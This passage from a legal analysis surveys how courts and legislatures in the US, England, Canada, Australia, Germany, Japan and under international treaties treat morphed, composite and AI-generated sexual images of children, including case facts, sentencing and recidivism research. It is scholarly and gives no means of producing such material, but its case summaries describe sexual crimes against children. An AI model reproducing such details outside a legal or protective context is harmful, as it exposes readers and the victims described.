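The earlier case, the Eighth Circuit's *United States v. Bach* (2005), concerned a picture emailed to Dale Bach. Someone had put the face of a well-known child entertainer on a photograph of another boy, who was naked and sexually posed. The government pointed out that such an image may have two victims, and warned that if the morphing provision fell, people could escape prosecution by pasting the faces of young stars over those of the children they had abused. The court upheld Bach's conviction because the picture recorded a crime against the boy whose body it showed, and because it created a lasting record of the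 entertainer seemingly engaged in sexual activity, so that he was "victimized every time the picture is displayed".

The judges in Bach said that this was not the typical morphing case, and that the provision might well violate the First Amendment in other cases. Judge Heaney, who agreed with the result, thought Bach might well have won if he had challenged the provision as overbroad rather than only as applied to him.

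Jeffrey Anderson's case is typical. He used a false name on Facebook to send sexual messages to his eleven-year-old half-sister. One was a picture of two adults having sex, in which he had replaced the woman's face with the girl's. He wrote in the caption that this was what they would do. He pleaded guilty to distributing CSAM, reserved his constitutional argument and was sentenced to ten years in prison.

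In *United States v. Anderson* (2014), the Eighth Circuit found the government's claim that the image was categorically unprotected "difficult to square" with *Stevens*. The picture in *Bach* recorded the abuse of the boy whose body it showed, whereas nobody abused a minor to produce Anderson's. On this reading, the injury to the child entertainer was not enough to put the image in *Bach* outside the First Amendment, though the *Bach* opinion had relied heavily on that injury. The court left open the possibility that morphed images belong to another historic category of unprotected speech that courts have not yet identified.

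Anderson still lost, because the court held that the law survived strict scrutiny on the facts of his case. The government has a compelling interest in protecting children's psychological well-being. Anderson compared the girl's injury to the indirect harms that the Supreme Court had found insufficient in 2002, such as the risk that a viewer might later abuse a child. The Eighth Circuit disagreed because those harms depended on somebody committing a further crime, while a morphed image directly injures the child it shows. The court reached this conclusion even though the bodies were clearly adult and the first audience was small. It found no less restrictive way to protect the girl than forbidding Anderson to send the picture.

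The two approaches will often lead to the same verdict for someone who distributes a morphed image, but they require the government to prove different things. If morphed images are a category of unprotected speech, the government only has to show that the image belongs to that category. Under strict scrutiny, it must justify each contested use of the law. The Eighth Circuit's justification depended on what Anderson had sent and to whom, so the same argument would be harder to make against someone who had kept a picture to himself.

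### The Fifth Circuit's answer in Mecham

Clifford Mecham took his computer to a repair technician, who found thousands of pictures of naked adults with children's faces and told the police in Corpus Christi, Texas. Officers recovered more than 30,000 files, all made with the faces of Mecham's four granddaughters, who were between four and sixteen in the photographs he used. He said he wanted to get back at his family after his daughter stopped him from seeing her children. He had emailed some videos to the eldest girl, but the grand jury charged him only with possession, over a video that used the face of the five-year-old. A judge convicted him after a trial on agreed facts and sentenced him to ninety-seven months.

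In *United States v. Mecham* (2020), the defendant relied on *Stevens* and *Anderson*. Judge Costa, writing for the Fifth Circuit, accepted that both sides had reasoned arguments but rejected the Eighth Circuit's reading. He first reasoned that a lower court could not treat one paragraph in *Stevens*, a case about animal videos, as overruling the Supreme Court's decisions on CSAM from *Ferber* to 2002, which had all mentioned reputational and emotional harm to children. The Court had no reason to discuss that harm in *Stevens*, since it could not be a ground for banning films of animals.

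Costa also reasoned that Mecham's argument, under which only records of sexual abuse would be unprotected, would threaten many convictions that don't involve morphing. Federal law has long covered the "lascivious exhibition" of a child's genitals, even without a sexual act. The Fifth Circuit had upheld the conviction of a man who filmed his stepdaughters with a hidden bathroom camera and cropped the pictures, and the New York law in Ferber itself covered lewd exhibition.

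This is a good argument against a narrow reading of Stevens, but it does not fully support the Fifth Circuit's conclusion. A man who secretly films a child records her own body, and a court could treat the filming itself as exploitation. The only image of his granddaughter in Mecham's video was an innocent picture of her face. Costa's argument about precedent is therefore more important. It is strong because the Supreme Court had repeatedly named the harm to reputation and feelings, but the Court had never had to decide whether that harm is enough by itself. It declined to hear Mecham's case, according to Jason's student note in the Alabama Law Review, *The First Amendment and Child Exploitation* (2025), which proposes a different basis for the rule.

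The Fifth Circuit nevertheless set aside Mecham's sentence. Federal sentencing guidelines recommend a longer term for material that portrays "sadistic or masochistic conduct", and the trial judge had applied this increase, raising the recommended range from 63–78 months to 97–121 months. Under Fifth Circuit precedent, an image is sadistic only if an objective observer would think it shows the victim in physical or emotional pain at the time the image was created. A child's later distress does not count, because almost every child would be distressed to learn of such pictures and the increase would then apply to almost every case. Sexual penetration of a young child meets the test. But the bodies in Mecham's images were obviously adult, and intercourse alone does not imply that an adult is in pain, so the court sent the case back for resentencing under the lower range.

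Hotaling had lost on the same point. One of his pictures made a girl appear partly nude, handcuffed and tied to furniture, and the Second Circuit held that this portrayed physical and mental cruelty. The Fifth Circuit accepted that result and cited the picture as an example of conduct that is painful or cruel even for an adult. But the Second Circuit also quoted an earlier ruling that a manipulated image of a real child does more emotional harm the more severe the conduct it shows. The Fifth Circuit does not count that harm, which comes after the image is made, towards this sentence increase.

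The reason Mecham won on his sentence also weakens the case for his conviction. If any viewer can see that the body is an adult's, few people will believe that a five-year-old did what the video shows, so the video is unlikely to harm her reputation. The rule must then depend mainly on the distress she may feel if she learns what her grandfather did with her picture. The majority courts usually mention reputational and emotional harm together, so they have not had to decide whether emotional harm alone would be enough.

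### State courts and state statutes

Federal law requires a link to interstate commerce, and Jason suggests that it therefore might not cover a collage of two photographs taken and printed in one state. She reports that she began her research after meeting a victim whose case federal prosecutors had declined for this kind of reason. A child's protection can therefore depend on state law, and some state courts have been much less willing to punish morphed images.

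The leading decision for defendants is the New Hampshire Supreme Court's *State v. Zidel* (2008). Marshal Zidel took photographs for a video yearbook at a children's summer camp. In July 2005 he gave the camp director three discs, and on one the director found images of girls' faces on the bodies of naked adults engaged in sexual acts. Zidel told the police that the pictures were his "personal fantasy". He was convicted on nine counts of possession and, according to the law professor Turley (2008), sentenced to up to seven years in prison.

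The court reversed, holding that possessing such pictures causes "no demonstrable harm" to the children whose faces they show. Distributing a morphed image might hurt a child, but the state may not ban speech because someone might commit a crime later. The court distinguished Osborne, where the children were victims whom the photographs could haunt, because the girls at the camp had taken no part in making the pictures and did not know about them. It added that Stanley protects what a person looks at in private. It limited its ruling to possession of images with adult bodies, and Zidel did not dispute that the state could punish distribution. Justice Hicks dissented, writing in a passage that Turley quotes that "a child need not actually engage in the sexual activity depicted" to be a victim.

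This reasoning fits the facts badly. The camp director had seen the pictures on a disc that Zidel gave him, and the girls' parents had identified their daughters. The court could treat the case as purely private possession because the state had charged it that way.

Two federal courts later tried to explain why Zidel did not apply to their cases. The Second Circuit pointed to the names and web coding on Hotaling's files. The Sixth Circuit argued that New Hampshire's statute was meant only to protect children from taking part in live sexual performances, whereas Congress expressly aimed to protect their privacy and reputations from altered pictures. A legislature could remove that second distinction by stating a broader purpose, but it could not so easily answer the finding that mere possession does the child no harm, on which the federal and state judges disagree.

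Other defendants won because of how legislators worded the law. In *People v. Gerber* (2011), a California Court of Appeal case, Gerber had given drugs to his thirteen-year-old daughter and photographed her in her underwear. Police also found pornographic pictures of women on which he had put her head. The state's possession offence covered images of a minor "personally engaging in or simulating sexual conduct", and the court held that a real child must have done one or the other. California had first used similar words in 1977, long before photo-editing software, to deter people from using children in pornography. The court reversed the possession conviction, but not every conviction in the case.

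The images in *Parker v. State*, decided in Florida the same year, were made without a computer. Parker, a Sunday school teacher, had cut children's heads out of photographs he had taken and pasted them onto pictures of nude or partly nude women. He pleaded no contest to ten counts and appealed. According to a Florida Legislature bill analysis, the possession offence applied to material that a person knows to include "any sexual conduct by a child". The appeals court reversed because no child had engaged in even simulated sexual conduct, and no reasonable viewer could think otherwise. Legislators later extended the law to portrayals of identifiable minors, which Jason describes as a partial reversal of the decision.

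Alabama's Court of Criminal Appeals reached the opposite result in 2010, under a statute that also did not mention morphing. It held that a composite picture was a "visual reproduction" of a person under seventeen engaged in sexual acts. Newer statutes can leave gaps too. Maryland's, as Jason describes it, covers even unrealistic images of a child, but only if someone made them with a computer, so it would not have covered Parker's collages.

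### Images that nobody else has seen

Reputation depends on what other people believe, so an image that only its maker has seen has not yet damaged the child's reputation, just as a libel does not defame anyone until someone else reads it. The comparison with defamation therefore supports punishing distribution but is a poor reason to punish possession.

Boland made a version of this argument, saying that a morphed image harms a child only if she learns of it while still a minor and suffers as a result. The Sixth Circuit replied that a collector of real abuse images could say the same, and nobody thinks he should go free. But the law has other grounds for punishing that collector, because his images record abuse and his demand encourages more of it. Neither ground applies to a face pasted onto a legal picture of an adult.

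The Sixth Circuit's better answer was that any digital image is now ready to circulate. The New Hampshire court would say that this is only a risk of a future crime, which the Supreme Court held insufficient in 2002. But the risks are not quite the same, because the harm feared in 2002 was the abuse of some other child, whereas a morphed image could reach other people and injure the child who is in it. The child cannot easily undo that injury, since punishment for distribution comes after the image has spread. This gives the government a respectable argument that a ban on possession is necessary and so passes strict scrutiny, but it does not exempt the ban from that test.

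The cases also suggest that "private" images are often less private than their owners suppose. A technician found Mecham's, and Zidel handed his to his employer. In October 2023, students at Westfield High School in New Jersey circulated explicit images that a classmate had made with AI, showing girls as young as fourteen. The argument about reputation is strongest in a case like that, where the images are realistic and the viewers know the girls.

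A defendant who has kept an image to himself may still have an argument under Stanley. The Fifth Circuit expressly left this open because Mecham had not raised it. The Anderegg ruling may encourage others to make the argument, but it concerned images that depicted no actual child. A child whose face appears in a morphed image has a better claim to the protection that Osborne gave the children in the photographs, although the market for images of abuse, which was central to that case, has little connection to her.

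### The argument from dignity

Jason accepts that reputation and distress cannot explain a ban on a crude image that nobody else has seen. No one has abused a child to make it, no viewer will think the scene took place, and a child who never hears of the image cannot suffer from it. A prosecution may even cause the harm the law is meant to prevent, since the jury will see the image and the child may learn that it exists.

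Jason's solution is to treat the making of the image as the wrong. Drawing on earlier scholars, including Audrey Rogers and Suzanne Ost, she argues that someone who uses a real child's picture for sexual gratification treats the child as an object, and so violates the child's dignity whatever happens next. American law already recognises some wrongs that the victim never notices. A person can commit battery against someone who is unconscious, doctors may not take a dead person's organs without consent even if there is no family to object, and the law usually keeps autopsy photographs from the public. Jason also thinks her approach would settle a question that many statutes leave open, which is whether an image must be convincing before a child "appears to be" engaged in sexual conduct. Under her approach it need not be, because the wrong is the use of the child.

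The dignity argument explains better than the majority's reasoning why many people would want to punish Mecham even if he had shown the videos to nobody, but it is harder to fit into First Amendment law. Jason's examples mostly involve someone's body or a decision to release a picture to the public, and a private collage involves neither. A man who writes down a sexual fantasy about a real child, or only imagines it, also treats her as an object. Under Stanley, the government may not control private thoughts, so anyone making the dignity argument must explain why it applies only to pictures. One possible reason is that other people may end up seeing a picture, but that relies on the risk of distribution, which the dignity argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

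Stevens is also an obstacle to Jason's argument. Under that decision, courts may not create a new category of unprotected speech just because they find a wrong serious enough. She would have to show either that dignity was always part of the CSAM exception or that it is a compelling interest. She finds some support in a footnote in Ferber about the individual's interest in "avoiding disclosure of personal matters", but she has to extend that interest from disclosure to cover the use of a child's image.

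### Whether the reasoning reaches adults

The majority courts' rule covers only children, although a morphed sexual image can also humiliate an adult and damage her reputation. The courts place morphed images within the exception for CSAM, which is confined to minors, and after Stevens they could not create a similar exception for adults merely because the injuries are alike. The Sixth Circuit seems to have assumed that its reasoning did not apply to adults. Its list of what Boland could have done instead included putting one adult's face on another and using pornographic images of adults, and it did not ask whether those adults would have to agree.

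The Eighth Circuit's approach could extend to adults more easily. Strict scrutiny does not require an image to fall into a category of unprotected speech, so a legislature could argue that a narrow ban on distribution is necessary to serve a compelling interest in protecting an identifiable adult from direct injury. It would have to show that the interest is as strong for an adult as the Supreme Court has held it to be for a child. One bill in Congress, the Preventing Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act, was limited to "realistic" depictions, and Jason reports that its supporters wanted to stop viewers from believing that the person had taken part. That aim is closer to defamation law than to the rule in Mecham, under which a crude image of a child is enough.

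The federal morphing provision already protects some adults. The definition of an identifiable minor includes a person "whose image as a minor was used" to make the picture, so a forty-year-old is covered if somebody alters a photograph taken when she was nine.

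## The view that what the image shows is enough, whoever is in it

American courts that punish morphed images still rely on there being a real child to protect. In England and Wales, Canada and Australia, a prosecutor can convict without identifying a child or showing that one exists, because the court decides what a viewer would see in the picture. So a realistic image of an invented child falls under the same offence as a photograph of a real one. Germany and Japan set different limits, and the treaties let states choose.

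### Pseudo-photographs in England and Wales

Parliament passed the Protection of Children Act in 1978 to stop people from using children to make indecent photographs. In 1994, it extended the Act to pseudo-photographs in response to digital manipulation. *Protection of Children Act 1978, Section 1* (1978) now makes it an offence to take or make an indecent photograph "or pseudo-photograph" of a child. *Protection of Children Act 1978, Section 7* (1978) defines a pseudo-photograph as an image, however made, "which appears to be a photograph", and does not require the child to exist. If the predominant impression is that the person shown is a child, the court must treat the image as showing a child, even if some of the physical features are an adult's.

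The Crown Prosecution Service, which conducts most prosecutions in England and Wales, has its lawyers ask whether an image would look like a photograph if printed, a test set out in *Indecent and Prohibited Images of Children*. If it would, they charge it as a photograph, and the guidance expressly allows this for AI-generated images.

The jury decides whether the image is indecent by recognised standards of propriety. The threshold is low, and an erotic pose can be enough. The jury also decides, without help from experts, whether the person is under eighteen. The maximum sentence is ten years for making or distributing an image and five for possessing it (Antoniou, 2013, *Possession of prohibited images of children*).

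The ten-year offence covers much of what most people call possession, because judges have read "make" to include downloading a picture or opening an email attachment. Someone who asks a generator for a realistic abuse image and receives it has very probably made a pseudo-photograph. England has no equivalent of Stanley, so a possession charge like the one in Anderegg's case would not fail there for the same reason.

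In 2008 Parliament extended the Act to tracings and other images "derived from the whole or part of a photograph", even if they do not look like photographs. If software redraws a photograph of a real child as a sexual cartoon, an English prosecutor has to prove only that the cartoon came from a photograph, is indecent and appears to show a child. The child need not still be recognisable, as she might have to be in an American prosecution. Read literally, "derived from" might cover everything produced by a model that learned from photographs, but the CPS guidance classifies AI-generated images by how they would look in print.

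### Prohibited images

Before 2010, English law punished people who published obscene drawings of child abuse but not people who merely owned them. *Coroners and Justice Act 2009, Section 62* (2009) made it an offence to possess a "prohibited image" of a child. The image must meet three conditions:

- it is pornographic, meaning that one must reasonably assume that somebody produced it solely or principally for sexual arousal;
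- it focuses solely or principally on a child's genitals or anal region, or portrays one of a list of sexual acts;
- it is "grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise of an obscene character".

*Coroners and Justice Act 2009, Section 65* (2009) defines an image of a child to include "an image of an imaginary child". The offence excludes photographs and pseudo-photographs, so in practice it covers cartoons, manga, drawings and computer graphics that don't look like photographs. The maximum sentence is three years. Antoniou attributes the higher threshold and lower penalty to the absence of a real victim. A picture of an invented child in an erotic pose may therefore be criminal if it looks like a photograph but lawful if it is plainly a drawing.

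The offence also gives more weight to context. A jury must consider an image from a graphic novel as part of the story, and may find that it is not pornographic even if it would seem so on its own. According to the official notes to the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009* (2009), a person is safe from prosecution for owning a film classified by the British film board, unless he has extracted a scene for sexual purposes. The law on indecent photographs is stricter. In a case Antoniou describes, a man named Murray recorded a television documentary that showed a doctor examining a young boy, then removed the commentary and edited the footage to focus on the boy's genitals. The Court of Appeal upheld the ruling that jurors could judge the edited images independently of the documentary.

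Age is harder to judge in a drawing than in a photograph. Antoniou doubts that anyone can tell a cartoon of a seventeen-year-old from one of an eighteen-year-old. Under the impression test, however, a defendant can't escape liability by giving a childlike figure a tail and calling it an animal.

### Reasons for disregarding who is in the picture

The British government wanted to protect children in general from people who look at such images or show them to a child. *Criminalising Fabricated Images of Child Pornography* (Ost, 2010) quotes the Home Office's 2007 consultation paper, which gave two main reasons for the new offence. Abusers might use the images to groom children, and the images might "fuel abuse of real children" by reinforcing a potential abuser's feelings. The Home Office admitted that it knew of no specific research on the link. It relied on the view of police and children's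 charities that the images legitimise harmful attitudes.

Another reason for this view is that it denies offenders the defence that a computer made their pictures. That defence gains an English defendant little, since the same offence covers both real and computer-made pictures. The CPS notes that people can also alter real photographs to look AI-generated, which was one of Judge Lee's worries in Anderegg. The English offence still covers the altered picture if it looks like a photograph, and if it does not, the prosecutor can show that it derives from one.

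The approach also makes proof easier, because police do not have to find the child, establish her date of birth or work out how somebody made the picture. In 2009 it had another practical advantage, according to the Ministry of Justice's response to the consultation (reproduced in *Anime Pornography News* on the anti-censorship site Melon Farmers). A possession offence would let police confiscate drawings, which they had no power to do. The Ministry expected very few prosecutions for drawings alone, because police generally found them alongside indecent photographs.

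The arguments about defences and proof are good reasons to treat a realistic generated image like a photograph. They do little to justify a ban on cartoons, because nobody mistakes a cartoon for a photograph and no defendant needs to claim that a computer drew it. The case for banning cartoons depends almost entirely on how they affect the people who see them.

### Canada's R v Sharpe

Canada's Supreme Court has upheld a ban on possessing sexual drawings of imaginary children, although the country's constitution protects free expression. Prosecutors charged John Robin Sharpe with possessing CSAM and with possessing it for distribution or sale. The Criminal Code covered any visual representation of a person who is, "or is depicted as", under eighteen and engaged in explicit sexual activity, as well as written material that advocates sexual crimes against children. Two courts in British Columbia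 found the ban on possession unconstitutional. In *R. v. Sharpe* (2001), all nine Supreme Court judges upheld it, although six read two exceptions into the law.

Chief Justice McLachlin, writing for the six, held that "person" includes imaginary human beings. The available evidence suggested that explicit material could be harmful whether or not it depicted actual children, and technology was already making real and imaginary children hard to tell apart. She also held that the test is what a reasonable observer would see. A picture's danger depends on how somebody can use it, such as to seduce a child, not on what its maker intended. A test based on the maker's intentions would also be almost impossible to apply.

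The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms allows limits on expression if the government can justify them in a free and democratic society. The government must have a pressing aim and use proportionate means. The means must have a rational connection to the aim and restrict expression no more than is reasonably necessary, and the benefits must outweigh the costs. The prosecution argued that possession leads to harm because the material:

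- distorts viewers' beliefs about sex with children;
- fuels fantasies that may lead to offences;
- helps abusers to groom victims;
- sometimes records the abuse of real children.

It also argued that a possession offence helps police to catch producers and distributors. Only the point about recorded abuse requires a real child.

The trial judge had asked for scientific proof of these links. McLachlin held that a "reasoned apprehension of harm" was enough. She accepted that the scientific evidence on distorted beliefs was "not strong", and that some studies suggested pornography might act as a substitute for offending, but she would not hold Parliament to a higher standard of proof than the subject allowed. A year later the U.S. Supreme Court rejected much the same arguments in Free Speech Coalition. Neither court had conclusive evidence, but the Canadian court resolved the uncertainty in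 favour of the legislature and the U.S. court in favour of the speaker.

McLachlin's first exception protects written or visual material that the accused created alone and holds alone, exclusively for personal use. Banning such material, she wrote, regulates expression "where it borders on thought", and the risk to children is small. Nobody exploits a child to make a private drawing, nobody else sees it, and it is unlikely to change the attitudes of the person who invented it. The second exception protects private recordings of lawful sexual activity, such as pictures a teenage couple make of each other and don't share. Both exceptions also apply to the offence of making the material, but neither applies if the person intends to show the material to anyone else. The accused only has to point to facts that support an exception, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

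It is unclear whether a generated image can qualify as something the accused created alone. The user writes a sentence or two, and a model that other people built from other people's pictures supplies nearly everything visible. A defendant could reply that using a tool made by others does not stop him from being the sole creator. But McLachlin's point about attitudes fits a generator poorly, because its user may see hundreds of detailed scenes that he did not imagine himself. In R v Fisher (2022), quoted in the online legal guide Criminal Notebook, a Saskatchewan appeal judge wrote that self-creation and complete privacy had both "weighed heavily" in the original exception, which suggests a narrow reading. If the company running an online generator keeps a copy of the picture, the user also has a privacy problem, because he is not the only person who holds it.

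The Court also read the Code's defence of artistic merit broadly, to protect anything a person could reasonably view as art. At Sharpe's trial in 2002, the judge convicted him over photographs but acquitted him over his written stories, which had some artistic merit. Parliament tightened the defence in 2005. A defendant now needs a legitimate purpose related to art, science, medicine, education or the administration of justice, and the act must not pose an undue risk of harm to people under eighteen.

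The child-safety research institute Childlight points out that the Code has no specific ban on AI-generated CSAM, so prosecutors rely on the Court's broad reading of the older wording. According to AI Justice Atlas' *Canada* (2026), the Court in 2025 described the production of deepfakes as "a present and growing danger for children worldwide".

### Australia

Australian federal law uses one definition for photographs, generated images and cartoons. Under section 473.1 of the Criminal Code, child abuse material includes material that depicts a person, "or a representation of a person", who is or appears to be under eighteen and in a sexual pose or activity. The depiction must also be one that reasonable people would regard as offensive in all the circumstances. This condition partly serves the same purpose as the obscenity threshold in England, but it applies to both realistic and unrealistic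 images.

The leading case on cartoons is McEwen v Simmons (2008), in which a man had pictures on his computer of child characters from *The Simpsons* in sexual acts. He argued that the characters were not persons. Justice Adams of the New South Wales Supreme Court held that a drawn figure can depict a person even if it departs from realistic human form, and upheld the convictions. He thought the legislation aimed partly to deter cartoons that might fuel demand for material that does involve abuse. This is close to the market argument that the U.S. Supreme Court found implausible in 2002, and it seems especially weak for cartoon characters. However, Justice Adams only had to interpret the statute, not test the argument against a constitutional right like the one in the First Amendment.

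The federal offences depend largely on use of the internet or a telephone network. State offences cover a person who makes an image at home and keeps it there.

### Germany and Japan

German law separates realistic depictions from obvious fiction, and the difference matters most for possession. Section 184b of the Criminal Code, which covers pornographic depictions of children under fourteen, punishes anyone who obtains or possesses content showing an actual event or one that is *wirklichkeitsnah* (close to reality). A photorealistic generated image meets that test because an ordinary viewer could take it for a record of something that happened. Possessing a plainly fictional drawing is not an offence under the section, but distributing one to the public is, with a sentence of three months to five years. The sentence for distributing actual or realistic content is six months to ten years.

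The separate section on fourteen- to seventeen-year-olds, section 184c, is narrower because its possession offence covers only material showing actual events. Germany therefore criminalises keeping a realistic image of an invented ten-year-old but not one of an invented sixteen-year-old. English law treats both the same way.

Japan's 1999 law on child prostitution and pornography applies only to depictions of real children. It defines a child as a person under eighteen and covers photographs, electronic records and other objects that visibly depict one. In 2014, parliament made simple possession for sexual purposes a crime but left out manga and animation. Article 175 of the Penal Code punishes people who distribute obscene material, including drawings, but not those who merely keep it for themselves.

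In January 2020, Japan's Supreme Court decided how this requirement applies to computer graphics. A graphic designer had used photographs of naked girls, published in the 1980s, to make realistic digital pictures, which he sold online. He argued that the pictures were new works and that the girls had grown up long before he made them. The Court confirmed that the law covers only depictions of real children. But it held that a picture made from photographs of a real child can qualify even if she had turned eighteen before it was made, as is also the case under the American morphing provision.

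The decision gives limited protection because a prosecutor must connect each picture to a particular real child. The trial court had convicted the designer over only three of the thirty-four pictures in the case. Making that connection is possible when the source is a known photograph, but much harder when a model has learned from millions of photographs. A fully synthetic image therefore remains outside Japan's CSAM law, however realistic it is.

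### The treaties and their opt-outs

Four treaties and an EU directive require states to criminalise CSAM. They differ on how they treat images of children who do not exist, and most allow a government to exempt such images.

| Instrument | Does it cover a child who does not exist? | What a state may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Optional Protocol on the sale of children (2000), articles 2 and 3 | It covers "any representation, by whatever means" of a child, without saying whether the child must exist | Possession without a purpose such as distribution or sale |
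| Budapest Convention on Cybercrime (2001), article 9 | Yes, if the image is realistic | Realistic images of invented children and images of adults who look like minors; also all procuring and possession |
| Lanzarote Convention (2007), article 20 | Yes, by implication from its opt-out | Production and possession of simulated representations or realistic images of a non-existent child |
| EU Directive 2011/93, articles 2 and 5 | Yes, if the image is realistic | Production and possession by the maker for private use, on certain conditions |
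| UN Convention against Cybercrime (2024), article 14 | It covers material that "depicts, describes or represents" a person under eighteen | Everything that does not represent an existing person |

The Council of Europe's explanatory report on the Budapest Convention accepts that there may be no real child for a realistic image to harm. It justifies including such images on the grounds that people may use them to persuade children to take part in sexual acts, and that they may support a subculture that favours abuse. The British government gave the same reasons in 2007, but the U.S. Supreme Court had rejected them in 2002. The United States therefore joined the Convention with a reservation that it would apply the provisions on apparent minors and realistic images only as far as its Constitution and federal law allow, and it gives obscenity offences as an example. Japan also made a reservation.

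The Lanzarote Convention lets a state choose not to punish people who produce or possess images of non-existent children, but this opt-out does not cover offering or distributing them. Critics who object mainly to punishing private possession hold a similar position.

The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, which monitors the Optional Protocol, has tried to resolve the uncertainty in the protocol's text. In 2019 guidelines, it urged states to include realistic depictions of children who do not exist. The guidelines are influential but do not bind governments. Five years later, in the UN cybercrime convention, governments agreed that a state may limit the offence to material about an existing person. The convention opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. Its wide opt-out is good evidence that governments still have not agreed on whether the offence should cover invented children.

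### The European Union

Directive 2011/93 sets minimum rules, so member states may punish more than it requires. Its definition of child pornography includes "realistic images" of a child in sexually explicit conduct, but it does not require states to ban cartoons. A state may also exempt a person who makes a realistic image and keeps it solely for private use, provided there is no risk that the image will spread and the maker did not produce it using pornographic material that shows a real child or a person who appears to be one. The drafters were probably thinking of somebody who alters an existing photograph, but the condition about source material raises a question about generators whose training data contained abuse images.

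The European Commission proposed a revised directive in February 2024 that would extend the definition from realistic images to "reproductions or representations", to make clear that it covers deepfakes and AI-generated material. The member states' governments agreed their position in December 2024. The European Parliament adopted its own in June 2025 and also asked for offences about AI systems designed for abuse. Negotiations between the institutions followed. Member states need time to write a new directive into national law, so the 2011 definition is still the relevant one for images made in 2026.

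### The objection that there is no victim

Critics object that a person who privately keeps a picture of an invented child has harmed nobody, so the state is punishing him for his fantasies. Ost develops the argument from John Stuart Mill's principle that only harm to others justifies making something a crime. She would still punish possession if the picture depicts real abuse or a recognisable child. On a broader idea of harm, she would also punish people who create or distribute invented images, because they help to spread harmful attitudes. But she finds it extremely difficult to justify punishing someone only for possessing an invented picture.

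She also considers whether disgust could justify the offence, since the statute uses the words "grossly offensive" and "disgusting". She accepts that these images would profoundly offend most people. But crimes of offence usually involve exposing other people to something, such as a picture on a billboard, and section 62 applies even to a person who has shown the picture to nobody. Publishing such pictures was already illegal, so if her argument is right, the possession offence Parliament added later is the least defensible part of the law.

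The government heard similar objections before it legislated. The Ministry of Justice's response, as reproduced by Melon Farmers, reported 87 replies to the consultation. Of those who stated a preference, 42 wanted further legislation and 21 wanted none. Some respondents said that drawings gave potential offenders a legal outlet, and many complained about the lack of research. Others answered that such research would be unethical because it would expose people to material that might make them dangerous. The Ministry agreed that creating these images harms no real child, but still considered a possession offence justified. Jenkins, in *A Critical Evaluation of the Justifications for the Criminalisation* (2018), likewise observes that the government could point only to potential harm.

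The Ministry made a concession to artists by adding the condition that an image must be obscene, because it did not want to make it a crime to own something that was lawful to publish. That is a reasonable answer to a gallery or a publisher, but it does not address Ost's concern about images that nobody publishes.

The judges in Sharpe took the complaint about thought more seriously, and the majority answered it with an exception for private creations. The three other judges would have allowed no exceptions. They thought the Supreme Court of Canada should have looked at the message of a picture, not at who made it or how. They also thought that sexual pictures of children violate children's dignity and equality merely by existing, and that Parliament can ban harmful material without controlling thought. This reasoning supports a ban on every kind of image, including a private sketch. But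 it comes close to punishing the idea itself, since a sketch that nobody else will see conveys its message only to the person who drew it. Ryder, in *The Harms of Child Pornography Law*, criticises the breadth of Canadian law and discusses some stories and paintings under the heading "harmless sexual representations".

Sweden's Supreme Court accepted a version of the objection in 2012. Lower courts had convicted a translator of Japanese comics over 39 drawings on his computer. The Supreme Court agreed that the drawings were pornographic and depicted children, but it held that punishing him for the unrealistic ones would restrict free expression more than the purpose of the law required. It considered only one drawing realistic, and it found his possession of that one defensible in the circumstances. A defendant with photorealistic images could not rely on the Court's reasoning about unrealistic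 drawings.

Even when courts convict, the absence of a victim can reduce the sentence. NCPAC's *R v Hijazi* (2025) summarises an Alberta case about a young man who had collected more than 4,000 images over nearly three years, some of them anime. The judge called possession of computer-generated abuse images grave, but held that it does not involve the same harm as material made by abusing real children and warranted a lower sentence.

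## Evidence on whether fully synthetic images harm real children

In 2002 the Supreme Court left room for the government to show a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between fully synthetic images and child abuse. Then and in Anderegg's case, the government alleged four kinds of harm: more offending, easier grooming, a stronger trade in real abuse images and harder enforcement. Most of the research concerns photographs and films of real abuse, and much of it predates image generators. Applying it to fully synthetic images assumes that both kinds affect people in the same way, which is part of the dispute.

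### Viewing and contact abuse

A footnote in the Anderegg opinion, available at Law.co, cites a finding from the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Federal Sentencing of Child Pornography* (2021) that 43.9% of people sentenced for possessing CSAM had engaged in "aggravating conduct" before or alongside that offence. The commission, which writes the federal sentencing guidelines, reviewed court documents on the 1,340 people sentenced in fiscal year 2019 for CSAM offences other than production, 569 of them for possession.

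The 43.9% figure is not limited to possessors who had abused a child, because aggravating conduct also includes earlier CSAM offences, soliciting a child online, and sexual chats with undercover officers posing as children. The commission also counted conduct that had never led to a conviction, including allegations in probation officers' sentencing reports. Across all 1,340 offenders, 48.0% had aggravating conduct under this definition. A recorded contact offence against a minor, which could be an attempt or an unproven allegation, appeared in 29.3% of cases, and 11.1% of offenders had been convicted of such an offence.

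Even a perfect count of past abusers would not show that images led them to abuse. The commission included conduct from any time before the images offence, so a man who abused a child in 1995 and first downloaded images in 2018 counts in the total. A sexual interest in children could also cause both behaviours without either causing the other. The sample contains only people the police caught, some of them because officers investigating an abuse complaint searched the suspect's computer and found images. Someone who looks at images for years and never touches a child is less likely to appear in the data. The commission also had no comparison group of similar people who had not viewed CSAM, so the data cannot show whether 43.9% is higher than it would otherwise have been.

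The results collected in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's earlier report, from 2012, show how much the choice of sample matters. In a Swiss study of 231 CSAM offenders, 1.0% had a previous conviction for a hands-on sex offence. In a study of 155 federal prisoners in a treatment programme at Butner, North Carolina, 85% had committed one. The source of the information matters too. *Contact sexual offending by men with online sexual offenses* (Seto, Hanson and Babchishin, 2011) pooled 21 samples covering 4,464 online offenders and found that 12% had an officially known history of contact offending. In the studies that used self-reports, the share was 55%, according to Public Safety Canada's *Internet Sexual Offenders*. Official records evidently miss much abuse, but the self-reports came from clinical settings, and men in treatment may not be typical.

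Follow-up studies start with an images offence and record later offences, so they at least establish the order of events. The largest synthesis, *A meta-analysis of recidivism rates* (Baskurt, Babchishin and colleagues, 2025), combined 30 samples with 25,978 people. According to official records, 1.5% committed a new contact sexual offence and 4.1% a new CSAM offence over an average of about five years. The rate of new contact offences was 0.6% among people whose only known sexual offences involved images, and 8.8% among those who already had both image and contact offences on their record.

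These figures make it unlikely that looking at abuse images commonly leads people to abuse children. They do not rule out a smaller effect, since 0.6% could be twice the rate the same men would have had without the images. They also count only detected offences, and rates were higher in the samples that relied on self-report. The people in these samples had already been through the justice system, which may have changed how they behaved. Most of the data come from the 2000s, before anyone could generate a photorealistic image from a typed description.

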